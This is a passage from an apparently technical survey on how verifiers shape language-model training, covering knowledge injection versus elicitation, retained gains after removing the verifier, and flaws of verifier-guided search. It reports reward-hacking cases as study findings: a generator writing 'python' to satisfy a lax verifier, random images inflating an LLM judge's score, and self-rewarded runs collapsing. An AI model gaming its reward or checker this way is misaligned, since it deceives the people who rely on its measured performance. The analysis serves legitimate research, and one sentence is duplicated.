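Some mistakes are worse than noise because the generator can learn to trigger them. In one experiment in the survey, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training, because writing the word was easier than solving the problem. A collapse like this would appear as a steep drop in the dose-response curve, even though missing facts didn't cause it. The experimenter can detect it by scoring rollouts with a trusted answer key during training, because the verifier's rewards will keep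 rising while true accuracy falls.

### Flat slopes and thresholds

A flat curve of gain against verifier knowledge is good evidence that the knowledge was in the generator only if the curve stays flat down to the point where the verifier knows nothing. Plesner and colleagues' curve is nearly flat up to 20% noise, but this shows only that the verdicts contained more information than training needed. A curve can also look flat because every run has reached the test's maximum score.

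If training fails below a certain level of verifier quality and works about equally well above it, the verdicts only have to be good enough to point the generator in the right direction, and further knowledge adds little. Injection wouldn't produce this threshold, because each additional fact in the key should add its own small gain.

Gupta and Joshi report a possible threshold from one study, in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse and judges with 92% or more improved it. Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a judge knows, though. If only one answer in ten is right, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, yet its J is zero and the model can learn nothing from it. Any accuracy threshold therefore depends partly on how often the generator is right.

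The verifier's knowledge may also matter more in longer training runs. In *Spurious Rewards*, the model's own majority vote worked nearly as well as the correct answer key over 300 steps, which suggests that outside knowledge hardly mattered over that period. But the survey describes longer runs in which every reward based only on the model's own judgements eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

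### Verifiers with a library

For factual questions, a natural way to give the verifier more knowledge is to let it look things up. This might be needed because reward models also make errors about unfamiliar facts, and these errors undermine training for factual accuracy, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues had earlier reported in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024).

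*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a knowledge base as part of the verifier. GPT-4o-mini splits the generator's reasoning into single factual claims and checks each against the most relevant entries. The reward combines the share of supported claims, a score for the final answer (2 if right, 1 if the generator declines to answer, −1 if wrong) and a score for correct format.

The published percentages for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 300 SimpleQA questions convert into these counts.

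| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Format reward only | 6 | 222 | 72 |
| Format and knowledge base | 6 | 242 | 52 |
| Format and final answer | 6 | 182 | 112 |
| All three parts (KnowRL) | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| All three, with refusals penalised | 3 | 236 | 61 |
| Supervised training | 23 | 250 | 27 |

KnowRL made the model more reliable, with 61 fewer wrong answers and 61 more refusals, but the number of right answers stayed at five. The reward for refusals explains most of the change, because a model that is right about 2% of the time gets far more reward by declining than by guessing.

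Comparing KnowRL with the untrained model changes every part of the reward at once. The fourth and fifth rows isolate the effect of the knowledge base, since they differ only in whether the verifier could check the reasoning. Right answers went from six to five, so the gain did not grow with what the verifier knew. The supervised run shows that the test could have detected an improvement. But *KnowRL* reports results on test questions, and the verifier had judged only the training questions. Testing for injection would require a half-key comparison, in which the knowledge base lacks some of the facts.

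*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tied the reward to what the base model could already express. Its method, KLCF, samples eight long answers to each training question from the base model, extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist. Training then needs no further lookups. KLCF rewards the generator for covering the checklist without contradicting it, and a second model, trained on the supported and refuted claims, scores the truthfulness of everything else.

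The checklist can't supply a fact that was missing from the base model's output, because every item on it came from that output. Wikipedia determined only which of the base model's claims were marked as true. Li and colleagues report better factual accuracy and coverage on several tests for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. To the extent that the checklist produced those gains, they count as elicitation. The truthfulness model's contribution is harder to classify, since that model may contain knowledge from its own earlier training.

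Li and colleagues also compared KLCF with rewards based on FActScore, a method that checks claims against outside sources. Those rewards made answers more precise but less complete, and KLCF balanced the two better. The FActScore verifier had more knowledge available and still did worse overall, but it also rewarded something different, because a model can score well on precision by saying little. A fairer test of whether the gain grows with the verifier's knowledge would keep KLCF's reward and add true facts to the checklist that the base model had never stated in its samples. If the trained model learned to state those facts, that knowledge could have come from the verifier, and a larger sample from the base model would show how many of them it could already produce.

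## Do knowledge questions and reasoning questions gain differently?

An experimenter can also use a task-swap design, which applies the same verifier's guidance to two sets of questions. Fact questions depend on a fact that the generator may lack, such as who makes the Volvo B58. Step questions state all the facts in the prompt and require only reasoning, such as finding the tallest of five people from a list of comparisons. If guidance only selects and sharpens answers that the generator already gives, step questions should gain more, because the generator has everything it needs to answer them correctly. Fact questions should gain as much only if the generator already holds the facts or the verifier passes them on.

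### Why raw gains mislead

Reweighting alone can produce a larger gain on reasoning questions if the knowledge questions are harder. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a right answer by four on every question. A knowledge question that starts at 2% then reaches 7.5%, and a reasoning question that starts at 30% reaches 63%. The reasoning question gains six times as many percentage points from the same change in odds.

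Gains also depend on the form of the answers. A model is more likely to break the required format or run out of tokens when answers are long, so training that fixes those problems helps most there. Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess correctly, so when a verifier with an answer key picks among many guesses, multiple-choice fact questions could gain more than open-ended step questions through luck alone.

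The choice of score can reverse the result. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) compared models with reasoning on and off, without a verifier. SimpleQA questions require a single fact, while FRAMES questions often require several, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" With reasoning on, GPT-5's score rose from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES.

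But GPT-5 had instructions to answer only when it was sure, and without reasoning it declined 55% of the SimpleQA questions and 75% of the FRAMES questions. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 45% without reasoning to 74% with it on SimpleQA, and from 58% to 81% on FRAMES, so by this measure the fact questions gained more. Because the model attempted different questions with and without reasoning, neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

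### Matching questions by success rate

Experimenters can remove the difference in difficulty by pairing each fact question with a step question that the base model gets right equally often. The rates must match question by question, not just on average. Suppose the base model gets each question in one set right 20% of the time, while in a second set it always gets a fifth of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong. Both sets average 20%, but picking the best of 16 answers with an answer key would raise the first set to 97% and leave the second at 20%.

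Measured success rates are noisy, so questions chosen for a particular score tend to move back towards their set's average when the model answers them again (regression to the mean). Suppose the true success rate is either 10% or 40% on every question, and the low rate applies to 80% of the fact questions but only 20% of the step questions. The experimenter samples ten answers to each question and pairs fact questions with step questions where each has exactly two right answers, so both groups appear to have a success rate of 20%. In a fresh batch of samples, the fact questions would average 14% and the step questions 31%. Measured against the original 20%, the fact questions would appear to lose 6 points and the step questions to gain 11, even if the guidance had no effect.

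The experimenter should therefore select questions with one batch of samples and measure the baseline with another. If the two groups differ in the new batch, the matching has failed and needs more samples per question. With 256 samples per question, the standard error at a 20% success rate is only 2.5 points. Dropping questions to make the new batch agree would reintroduce the bias, so any further selection requires another new batch.

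Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, used noisy scores to build a set of science questions that need reasoning. From 15,567 questions, they kept 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little reasoning and right with a lot. A question that a model gets right half the time, however long it reasons, has a one-in-four chance of passing this test. Some of the 1,260 were therefore probably included by chance, although human reviewers attributed 90% of a sample of the errors to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

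GPT-5 was not used to select the questions, so its results are a fairer check. The gap between its high and low reasoning settings grew from 3.0 points on the full set to 12.2 on the selected one. But the selection also removed many questions that models nearly always or never solve, which would widen almost any gap.

Matching also makes it harder to tell where knowledge came from. If the base model lacks a fact, it does no better than guessing, and the experimenter may find few step questions that are equally hard. Matched sets therefore tend to leave out the facts that would reveal injection.

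### Putting the facts in the prompt

A stronger design compares two versions of the same question, one with the necessary facts in the prompt and one without. The experimenter gives both versions to the base model and the guided model. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Base model | Guided model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts not in the prompt | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Facts in the prompt | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

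The interaction is the gain when the prompt supplies the facts minus the gain when it doesn't, here +5 points. If guidance taught the model to reason better from facts it has, the gain should be larger with the facts supplied, making the interaction positive. If guidance gave the model the facts or helped it recall them, supplying them in the prompt should shrink the gain, making the interaction negative. The experimenter would still have to test held-out facts to tell whether a negative interaction came from giving the model new facts or from helping it recall ones it already had.

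The sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. In the table, the interaction is positive in percentage points but negative in odds, since guidance multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.25 without the facts and by only 2 with them. Ideal reweighting multiplies the odds, so odds are the more natural scale for testing whether guidance did anything beyond reweighting. An interaction that has the same sign on both scales is more convincing.

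Adding facts to a prompt also makes it longer and shows the model which facts matter. An experimenter can control for length by adding irrelevant facts instead, and can make the useful facts less obvious by mixing them with others from the same subject.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that adding relevant knowledge to the prompt lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B across five tasks by 5.4%, but raised the scores of two versions trained with reinforcement learning by 4.3% and 4.2%. This suggests that the training taught the model to use supplied facts. But the original model is very sensitive to its prompt, as the effect of its chat template showed, so the extra text may have confused it regardless of content.

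Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with supervised training, so their results are more relevant to the experimental design than to verifiers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on science questions. Each prompt included a list of general facts, extracted either from the tested model's own reasoning or from DeepSeek-R1's. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

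| Model and test | With its own facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts | Interaction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | 34.2 → 39.5 | 47.2 → 53.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.1 → 36.2 | 43.6 → 53.8 | +3.1 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 59.0 → 66.9 | 68.9 → 74.0 | −2.8 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 47.7 → 59.7 | 60.5 → 69.0 | −3.4 |

The interactions are small and differ in sign, so training and outside facts mostly helped independently. In all four comparisons, giving the untrained models DeepSeek-R1's facts helped them more than training did, by about 1 to 8 points. These margins may overstate the value of the facts themselves, because DeepSeek-R1 had also selected the facts relevant to each question.

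 These margins may overstate the value of the facts themselves, because DeepSeek-R1 had also picked out which facts were relevant to each question.

### Longer reasoning on fact-heavy questions

Zhao and colleagues varied both access to facts and the amount of reasoning. They gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions about obscure subjects, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, accuracy didn't change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 points. But a model that reasons for longer can also search more, so part of the gain with search may come from finding more facts rather than using them better.

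They also varied the length of reasoning in 14 models, without search, on three sets of fact-heavy questions. Most models did not consistently improve. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was an exception, gaining over 6 points on SimpleQA as its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit had often cut its reasoning short. Longer reasoning also made some models guess more often. On SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer with shorter reasoning.

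Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a theorem about arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from the question. A model computes its reasoning from its weights and the question, so the reasoning can't contain more information about the answer than the weights do. If the answer is equally likely to be any of m options and the weights hold I bits about it, the error rate is at least

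1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m.

For a random three-digit code that the model has never seen, I is zero and the formula gives an error rate of at least 90%. The true rate is 99.9%, so the bound is loose. The bound also doesn't apply once a verifier judges the answers, because the verdicts add outside information. Any gain on arbitrary facts from longer reasoning alone must therefore come from the generator or from luck.

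### The same questions with invented names

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (*SynthWorlds*, 2025) matched questions by renaming everything in them. They took about 161,000 linked facts from the Wikidata database and produced two sets of documents that differ only in names and dates. In the invented version, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, so its name still hints at its location. They wrote 1,200 pairs of multi-hop questions, which require a model to link several facts. The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1 score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

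| What the model could use | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| The right documents, mixed with others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Documents from a single search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Documents from repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |

The real-name and invented versions were about equally hard for GPT-5-mini when it had the right documents, so its advantage on real names without them came from memorized facts. Memorized facts can also lower scores. With the documents supplied, gpt-oss-120b scored 9.2 points higher on the invented version.

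Search didn't remove the advantage, partly because it worked less well on unfamiliar names. A single search found 56% of the necessary documents in the real world and 45% in the invented one. For a clean crossing, experimenters should therefore put the documents directly in the prompt.

The question pairs in *SynthWorlds* would suit a test of guidance, though the paper doesn't run one. Guidance that only improved recall should raise the score on questions with real names when the model answers from memory, and leave the score on the invented version unchanged. Guidance that improved reasoning should raise the scores on both versions when the documents are in the prompt.

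### Training on fictional worlds

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (March 2026) tested whether reasoning learned from invented facts carries over to real ones. It used GRPO to train four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 computer-generated questions at a time. One generator, PhantomWiki, invents worlds of 25 people and asks questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The prompt included articles about all 25 people, so the models never had to recall a fact.

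The researchers then tested the models on five sets of multi-hop questions, including the real-name version of *SynthWorlds*, again with the documents in the prompt. Training on PhantomWiki raised the F1 scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 56% to 131% in relative terms. Even training on generated arithmetic problems raised its F1 score on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.48. Supervised training on worked solutions to the same problems raised it only to 0.40, although the model did better on the arithmetic itself.

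To measure the effect of formatting, the researchers trained each model with a reward only for putting its answer in the required tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA from 0.02 to 0.43 and hardly changed Qwen3-0.6B's. They conclude that formatting explains none of the gain for the Qwen3 models. But Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with the format reward and to 0.67 with arithmetic training, so formatting may explain more than half of the gain from arithmetic training. However, each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

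The verifier held only fictional answers, so it can't have supplied the facts in the real questions. Qwen3-0.6B's gains are therefore good evidence that training on verdicts can improve reasoning from given facts. Because the prompts always contained the facts, the experiment doesn't show whether recall also improved. The gains were less consistent for the larger models, which had four and seven billion parameters. Memory limits forced the researchers to use fewer rollouts for those models, so model size may not be the reason.

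### Combining recall with given facts

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (December 2025) combines knowledge and reasoning in a single question. A prompt might state that Amina Khan is a company's new chief editor and ask for her business partner's occupation, which the model has to recall. All the people are fictional, and the model learned about some of them from biographies during supervised training.

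The researchers compared two ways of preparing a model for GRPO. One used supervised training on the component skills separately, with some questions that required recall and others that required reading the prompt. The other used supervised training on combined questions from the start. Both models were then trained with GRPO on combined questions. The table shows percent accuracy before and after GRPO on two kinds of new question.

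| Model and preparation | New combinations of familiar relations | Relations that appeared in no training question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, component skills | 26.9 → 66.7 | 22.4 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, combined questions | 60.2 → 67.4 | 26.1 → 33.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, component skills | 20.4 → 58.8 | 20.8 → 36.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, combined questions | 41.0 → 71.5 | 10.5 → 17.1 |

After GRPO, models that had learned both component skills did much better on unfamiliar relations, while models that had learned only one improved far less. On new combinations of familiar relations, however, the training before GRPO made little difference for Qwen, and Llama did better when it had started with combined questions.

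The coverage curves split the same way. For the model prepared with component skills, the GRPO-trained version stayed ahead up to 512 attempts. For the one prepared with combined questions, the two curves met by about 32 attempts. The paper concludes that GRPO can build new combinations of skills, but only if the component skills are already there. A model that fails 512 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.6%, so the curves show that the model rarely combined the skills before GRPO, not that it couldn't. Reinforcement learning also isn't the only way to get this result, since supervised training on a mixture of all three kinds of question reached 43.3% on unfamiliar relations, compared with 50.9% for GRPO in the same set of comparisons.

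The researchers located the first error in each answer to questions that the model prepared with component skills got wrong both before and after GRPO. Before GRPO, 86% of these errors were in using facts from the prompt. Afterwards, 70% were in recalling facts. The first error also came later, on average 72% of the way through the chain of facts instead of 19%. GRPO had mostly taught the model to read the prompt and connect its contents to what it remembered, and recall had become the main obstacle.

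### Where the distinction breaks down

Few questions require only facts or only reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) therefore places 24 benchmarks on a continuum by how much a model must transform what it retrieves. FRAMES, for example, requires several steps, but a model without search must also remember every fact involved.

Reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that recall improved when the reasoning text was meaningless filler and when it was a list of related facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models outperformed ordinary ones by a wider margin when the models had to pass through more levels of a hierarchy to reach a stored fact. A model can therefore improve on fact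 questions by reasoning better, without learning any new facts.

Step questions can also depend on recall. Li and colleagues tested whether mathematics training had given their models new scientific facts. They quizzed Qwen, before and after the training, on facts that the trained version had used to answer GPQA questions. It got 72.3% right before and 73.0% after, so the training had added almost none of those facts. Yet on MMLU-Pro, the untrained model scored 63.7% when its prompt included facts from the trained model's reasoning and 59.0% when the facts came from its own reasoning. Part of the apparent gain in reasoning was therefore better recall of the relevant facts.

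Scoring each step of an answer avoids the need to label whole questions as knowledge or reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) checks the facts in each step against outside sources and separately measures how much the step raises the probability of the right final answer. Reinforcement learning raised the average knowledge score on medical questions by 12.4 points. The verifier need not have supplied any medical facts, since the score also rises if a model learns to leave out claims that are likely to be wrong.

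## What is left when the verifier is removed?

A verifier can improve a system's answers by picking the best ones, and it can improve the generator itself through training. Published results often combine the two gains. An experimenter can separate them by testing the base model and the trained model, each with and without the verifier.

| | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
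| Base model | 30% | 52% |
| Trained model | 44% | 57% |

Selection raises the base model's score by 22 points. Training raises it by 14 points, and the trained model keeps those 14 after the experimenter disconnects the verifier. This is the amortized gain. The retained share compares it with the gain from selection:

(trained − base) / (guided − base) = (44 − 30) / (52 − 30) = 64%,

where "guided" means the base model with the verifier. The fourth score shows how much the verifier can still add. In this example it adds 13 points to the trained model, compared with 22 to the base model.

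The retained share measures how much of a gain remains in the generator without the verifier, but not where the gain came from. It could be 100% whether training added new facts to the generator or only elicited facts it already had.

As in tests on held-out facts, the experimenter needs to score trained and new questions separately. A gain that remains only on the trained questions suggests that the generator stored the answers. A gain that extends to new questions suggests a better procedure or better recall, unless better formatting or guessing explains it. If no gain remains on either set, the verifier's selection may account for all of the improvement seen before it was removed, or the training may have failed.

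### How search results get into the weights

The methods for training a generator to reproduce the gains from search come from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration and applied it to Hex. A tree search looks ahead from a position and finds a better move than the neural network would choose without searching. The network then trains to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next round. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why the method needs both parts. A search finds a strong move in one position, but the result doesn't apply to other positions, while a network can generalise.

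AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, used the same cycle. It started with the rules and no human games, played against itself, and trained its network to predict the winner of each game and the moves its search selected. It became stronger than any human player.

AlphaZero could learn chess from its own games because chess knowledge follows from the rules. With unlimited time, a player could derive the best move from the rules alone. A program that knows the rules can play a line of moves to its end and see who wins, so each game supplies consequences to learn from, and a lesson from one position often helps in similar ones. An arbitrary fact, such as Tavia Morrow's locker code, has no such consequences and can't be derived, even with unlimited time. AlphaZero's success therefore doesn't show that a generator can learn everything from verdicts alone.

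Programs and formal proofs are more like chess, because a generator can learn from how they fail, while most real facts are more like the locker code. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), language models acting as verifiers helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on tests of factual knowledge. The paper's explanation is that checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

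The simplest form of expert iteration for language models is rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own accepted answers. Best-of-n distillation aims to make a single answer from the trained model as good as the best of n from the base model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) does this by moving the model's distribution of answers towards the best-of-n distribution, using a mixture of forward and reverse KL divergence.

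According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of distillation can at most match best-of-n selection from the base model, but further rounds can go beyond it. Suppose a verifier with an answer key picks the best of 16 answers to the B58 question. The chance of "Volvo" rises from 1.2% to 18%, and a perfectly distilled model would then give that answer 18% of the time in a single sample. Picking the best of 16 from that model raises the chance to 95%. Two rounds of 16 samples are therefore equivalent to picking the best of 256 from the base model, because the chance of failure after both rounds is (1 − p)¹⁶ˣ¹⁶, where p is the original 1.2%.

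Distillation doesn't need an outside verifier. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) sampled 50 answers per question and fine-tuned each model on the one to which it assigned the highest probability. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy rose by a relative 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, compared with the model's default answers before fine-tuning. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. The paper also notes that training can replace many parallel attempts with one, but that earlier research suggests it can't replace a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last.

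### How much of the gain survives

Three experiments from 2026 report enough scores on questions outside the training data to calculate a retained share. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) gave a Qwen3-4B model two examples of how to transform text, such as names or dates, and had it write a short program that did the same. An exact checker ran each program on further examples. Strozzi fine-tuned the model for two rounds on its own correct programs, starting from a version that had already learned the programming language.

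*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to programming problems from the APPS collection, with unit tests as the verifier, and to complete video games. For the games, the verifier launched each project and rejected it if the game engine reported an error. The test games came from four genres absent from training.

In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), Qwen3 models checked their own mathematics solutions in several rounds of prompts, without an answer key. The table gives percentages. The verifier could choose among 32 attempts per game and up to eight attempts per question in the other tests.

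| Test | Base alone | Base with verifier | Trained alone | Trained with verifier | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier tasks | 25.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 53.0 | 61 |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | 22.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 46.0 | 68 |
| Zhou and colleagues, APPS | 20.4 | 41.5 | 25.5 | 44.8 | 24 |
| Zhou and colleagues, games | 8.8 | 84 | 42.2 | 100 | 44 |
| Lee and Liang, 4B model, AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 69.3 | – | 115 |
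| Lee and Liang, 8B model, AIME 2026 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 64.7 | – | 47 |

The retained share varies partly because the guided score is defined differently across rows. In the first four rows it is coverage, the score with a verifier that never misses a right answer. On Strozzi's easier tasks, the same trained model has a retained share of 61% when the guided score is the base model's coverage with eight attempts. The share falls to 29% with 64 attempts, where coverage was 68.0%. It is 156% with a verifier that saw only the two given examples, where the guided score was 33.5%.

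The retained share can therefore exceed 100%. The models in Lee and Liang's experiment sometimes misjudged their own answers, so selection at test time missed some correct ones. Training could skip questions on which the model approved no answer, and the trained model could use what it had learned from thousands of other questions. The ratio is also unstable when selection helps little. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 9.7% on AIME 2026 at first, 10.7% with selection and 12.7% after training, which gives a retained share of 300%. Experimenters should always report the scores along with the ratio.

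The share can be negative. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned speech generators on the samples that a speech recogniser had transcribed most accurately. The failure rates of two models that already failed on few prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.3% and from 10.8% to 14.2%.

Two controls in the games experiment show that the selection itself mattered. With the launch test, one round of training brought the model to 13.6%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the test with a lenient check that accepted nearly everything, one round left the model at 8.6%, no better than before. When they added copies of the reference projects instead of the model's own, it fell to 5.6%. The launch test had rejected 815 of the model's first 888 training projects, and all 815 contained code that the engine couldn't parse. The model probably learned mainly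 to avoid such errors, which is a better procedure rather than a set of stored answers.

In the APPS experiment, the model solved 527 of the 1,500 training problems before training and 660 after one round, with eight attempts per problem each time. This nine-point rise is larger than the three-point rise in coverage on new problems, but memorisation could explain much of the difference. With eight new attempts per problem, the untrained model would again solve about 527 problems, though not exactly the same ones. A model that had memorised its accepted programs would solve nearly all of the original 527 again, plus some others by chance.

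Including wrong answers in the training data reduced the gain much more than leaving out right ones did. With the number of programs held fixed, Zhou and colleagues found a gain of 7.4 points when all were correct and 3.6 points when half were. In a related test, hiding three quarters of the correct programs from the selection made no measurable difference. So a verifier can miss most right answers and still train the generator well, as long as it accepts few wrong ones and enough right ones remain.

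### What the verifier can still add

On Strozzi's easier tasks, the verifier added 20.5 points to the base model and 15 to the trained one. Some decline is natural, because the trained model makes fewer mistakes for the verifier to correct. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them as a driver of self-improvement. If so, gains should shrink as the gap closes. In four repeats of Strozzi's training, coverage on the easier tasks rose by 7.2 points on average in the first round and 1.9 in the second.

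Training can also teach the generator to check its own work. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models that checked themselves gained almost nothing when the same model checked their answers again, but verifiers from other model families still helped. Removing the outside verifier therefore doesn't remove all verification, and part of the gain that remains may come from the generator's habit of checking its own work.

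Some methods train a model for use with a verifier. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to maximise the score of the answer that best-of-n selection returns. On MATH, Gemma 2B did better with selection after this training than after distillation of the best of 16 answers. A high score with the verifier doesn't show how well such a model would do without it, because the training might produce varied answers that give the verifier more to choose from but improve the model little when it has only one attempt.

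### When more search stops helping

The gain from selection can level off as the number of samples grows. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed this early on by drawing up to 10,000 answers per question. On MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meaning the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of majority voting and reward-model selection hardly improved, with the largest gain being from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't select a right answer that appears only rarely, and the reward model seldom picked it out.

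Extra samples helped more when unit tests checked them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. But 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program.

The measured effect of removing a verifier also depends on how the system used its scores. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), choosing the top-scored of 128 solutions was more than 10 points less accurate than taking a vote weighted by score. An experimenter who simply chose the top-scored solution would underestimate the guided score and overestimate the retained share.

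Using a verifier to guide search can give worse results than generating without one. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, with a verifier trained to estimate whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

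| Finished solutions | Easiest problems | Middle level | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |

The search fell behind even though it generated about eight candidate steps for every one it kept. In 77–89% of failed searches, the generator produced partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer, but the verifier discarded all of them at some step. Small error rates compound over a long solution. If a verifier keeps a good path 95% of the time at each of ten steps, the path survives all ten only about 60% of the time. Extra paths help little if the verifier repeatedly rejects the same good idea, which plain sampling would never discard.

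Choosing partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores, kept a good path more often than always taking those with the top scores. Yu and colleagues did not test larger verifiers, which might misjudge fewer paths. Their results still show that a trained model can beat guided search only because the search has become worse, so experimenters should also compare the model with plain sampling.

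### Unequal compute

The four scores often come from very different amounts of computation. In Lee and Liang's experiment, the guided model could use 168 calls per question, eight to write solutions and 160 to check them, while the trained model used one. Training also required sampling and checking eight solutions for each of 53,125 questions, which could take about 8.9 million calls. If we count only these calls, training might not reduce the total until the model had answered about 53,000 new questions.

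*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows how much the search budget can change a comparison. It trained a small chess network to imitate a larger one. When both used 25 searches per move, the large network was 176 Elo points stronger, which gives it an expected score of 73%. When the small network got 58 searches, which took about as much computing time as the large network's 25, the gap fell to 38 points and the expected score to 56%. The large network's advantage also grew with deeper search. Experimenters should compare the base and trained models at the same budget, and repeat the comparison at several budgets.

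### The verifier as final judge

If the verifier used in training also grades the final test, a generator that has learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes will appear to have improved. The games in Zhou and colleagues' experiment came with an official judge, a language model that views each game as it runs. Replacing plain coloured shapes with images raised the judge's artwork score by a factor of 1.8, even when the images were chosen at random and the game's code stayed the same.

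Zhou and colleagues trained with the launch test instead, then had a separate judge check whether each game matched its written brief. The share of projects that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2%, while the share that launched and also matched the brief rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The improvement was real, but smaller than the launch rate alone suggested. Among the projects that launched, the share that matched the brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

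The same independent judge should grade all four combinations of model and verifier. The verifier's error rates can change because the trained model makes different mistakes from the base model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring these error rates whenever the generator changes.

### Answers left in prompts or memory

A verifier's feedback can remain available after the verifier is disconnected. An AI agent may have saved accepted answers in a notes file, or its developers may have added them to the prompt as examples. The agent could then repeat the verifier's facts without having learned them. The generator may also still have a search tool or database that contains the same facts.

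The experimenter should start the trained model in a new session with an empty memory, the original prompt and no access to the verifier's sources. A useful extra test is to give the base model the saved notes. If the base model matches the trained model when both have the notes, and the trained model loses its advantage when neither has them, the gain was in the notes and not in the weights.
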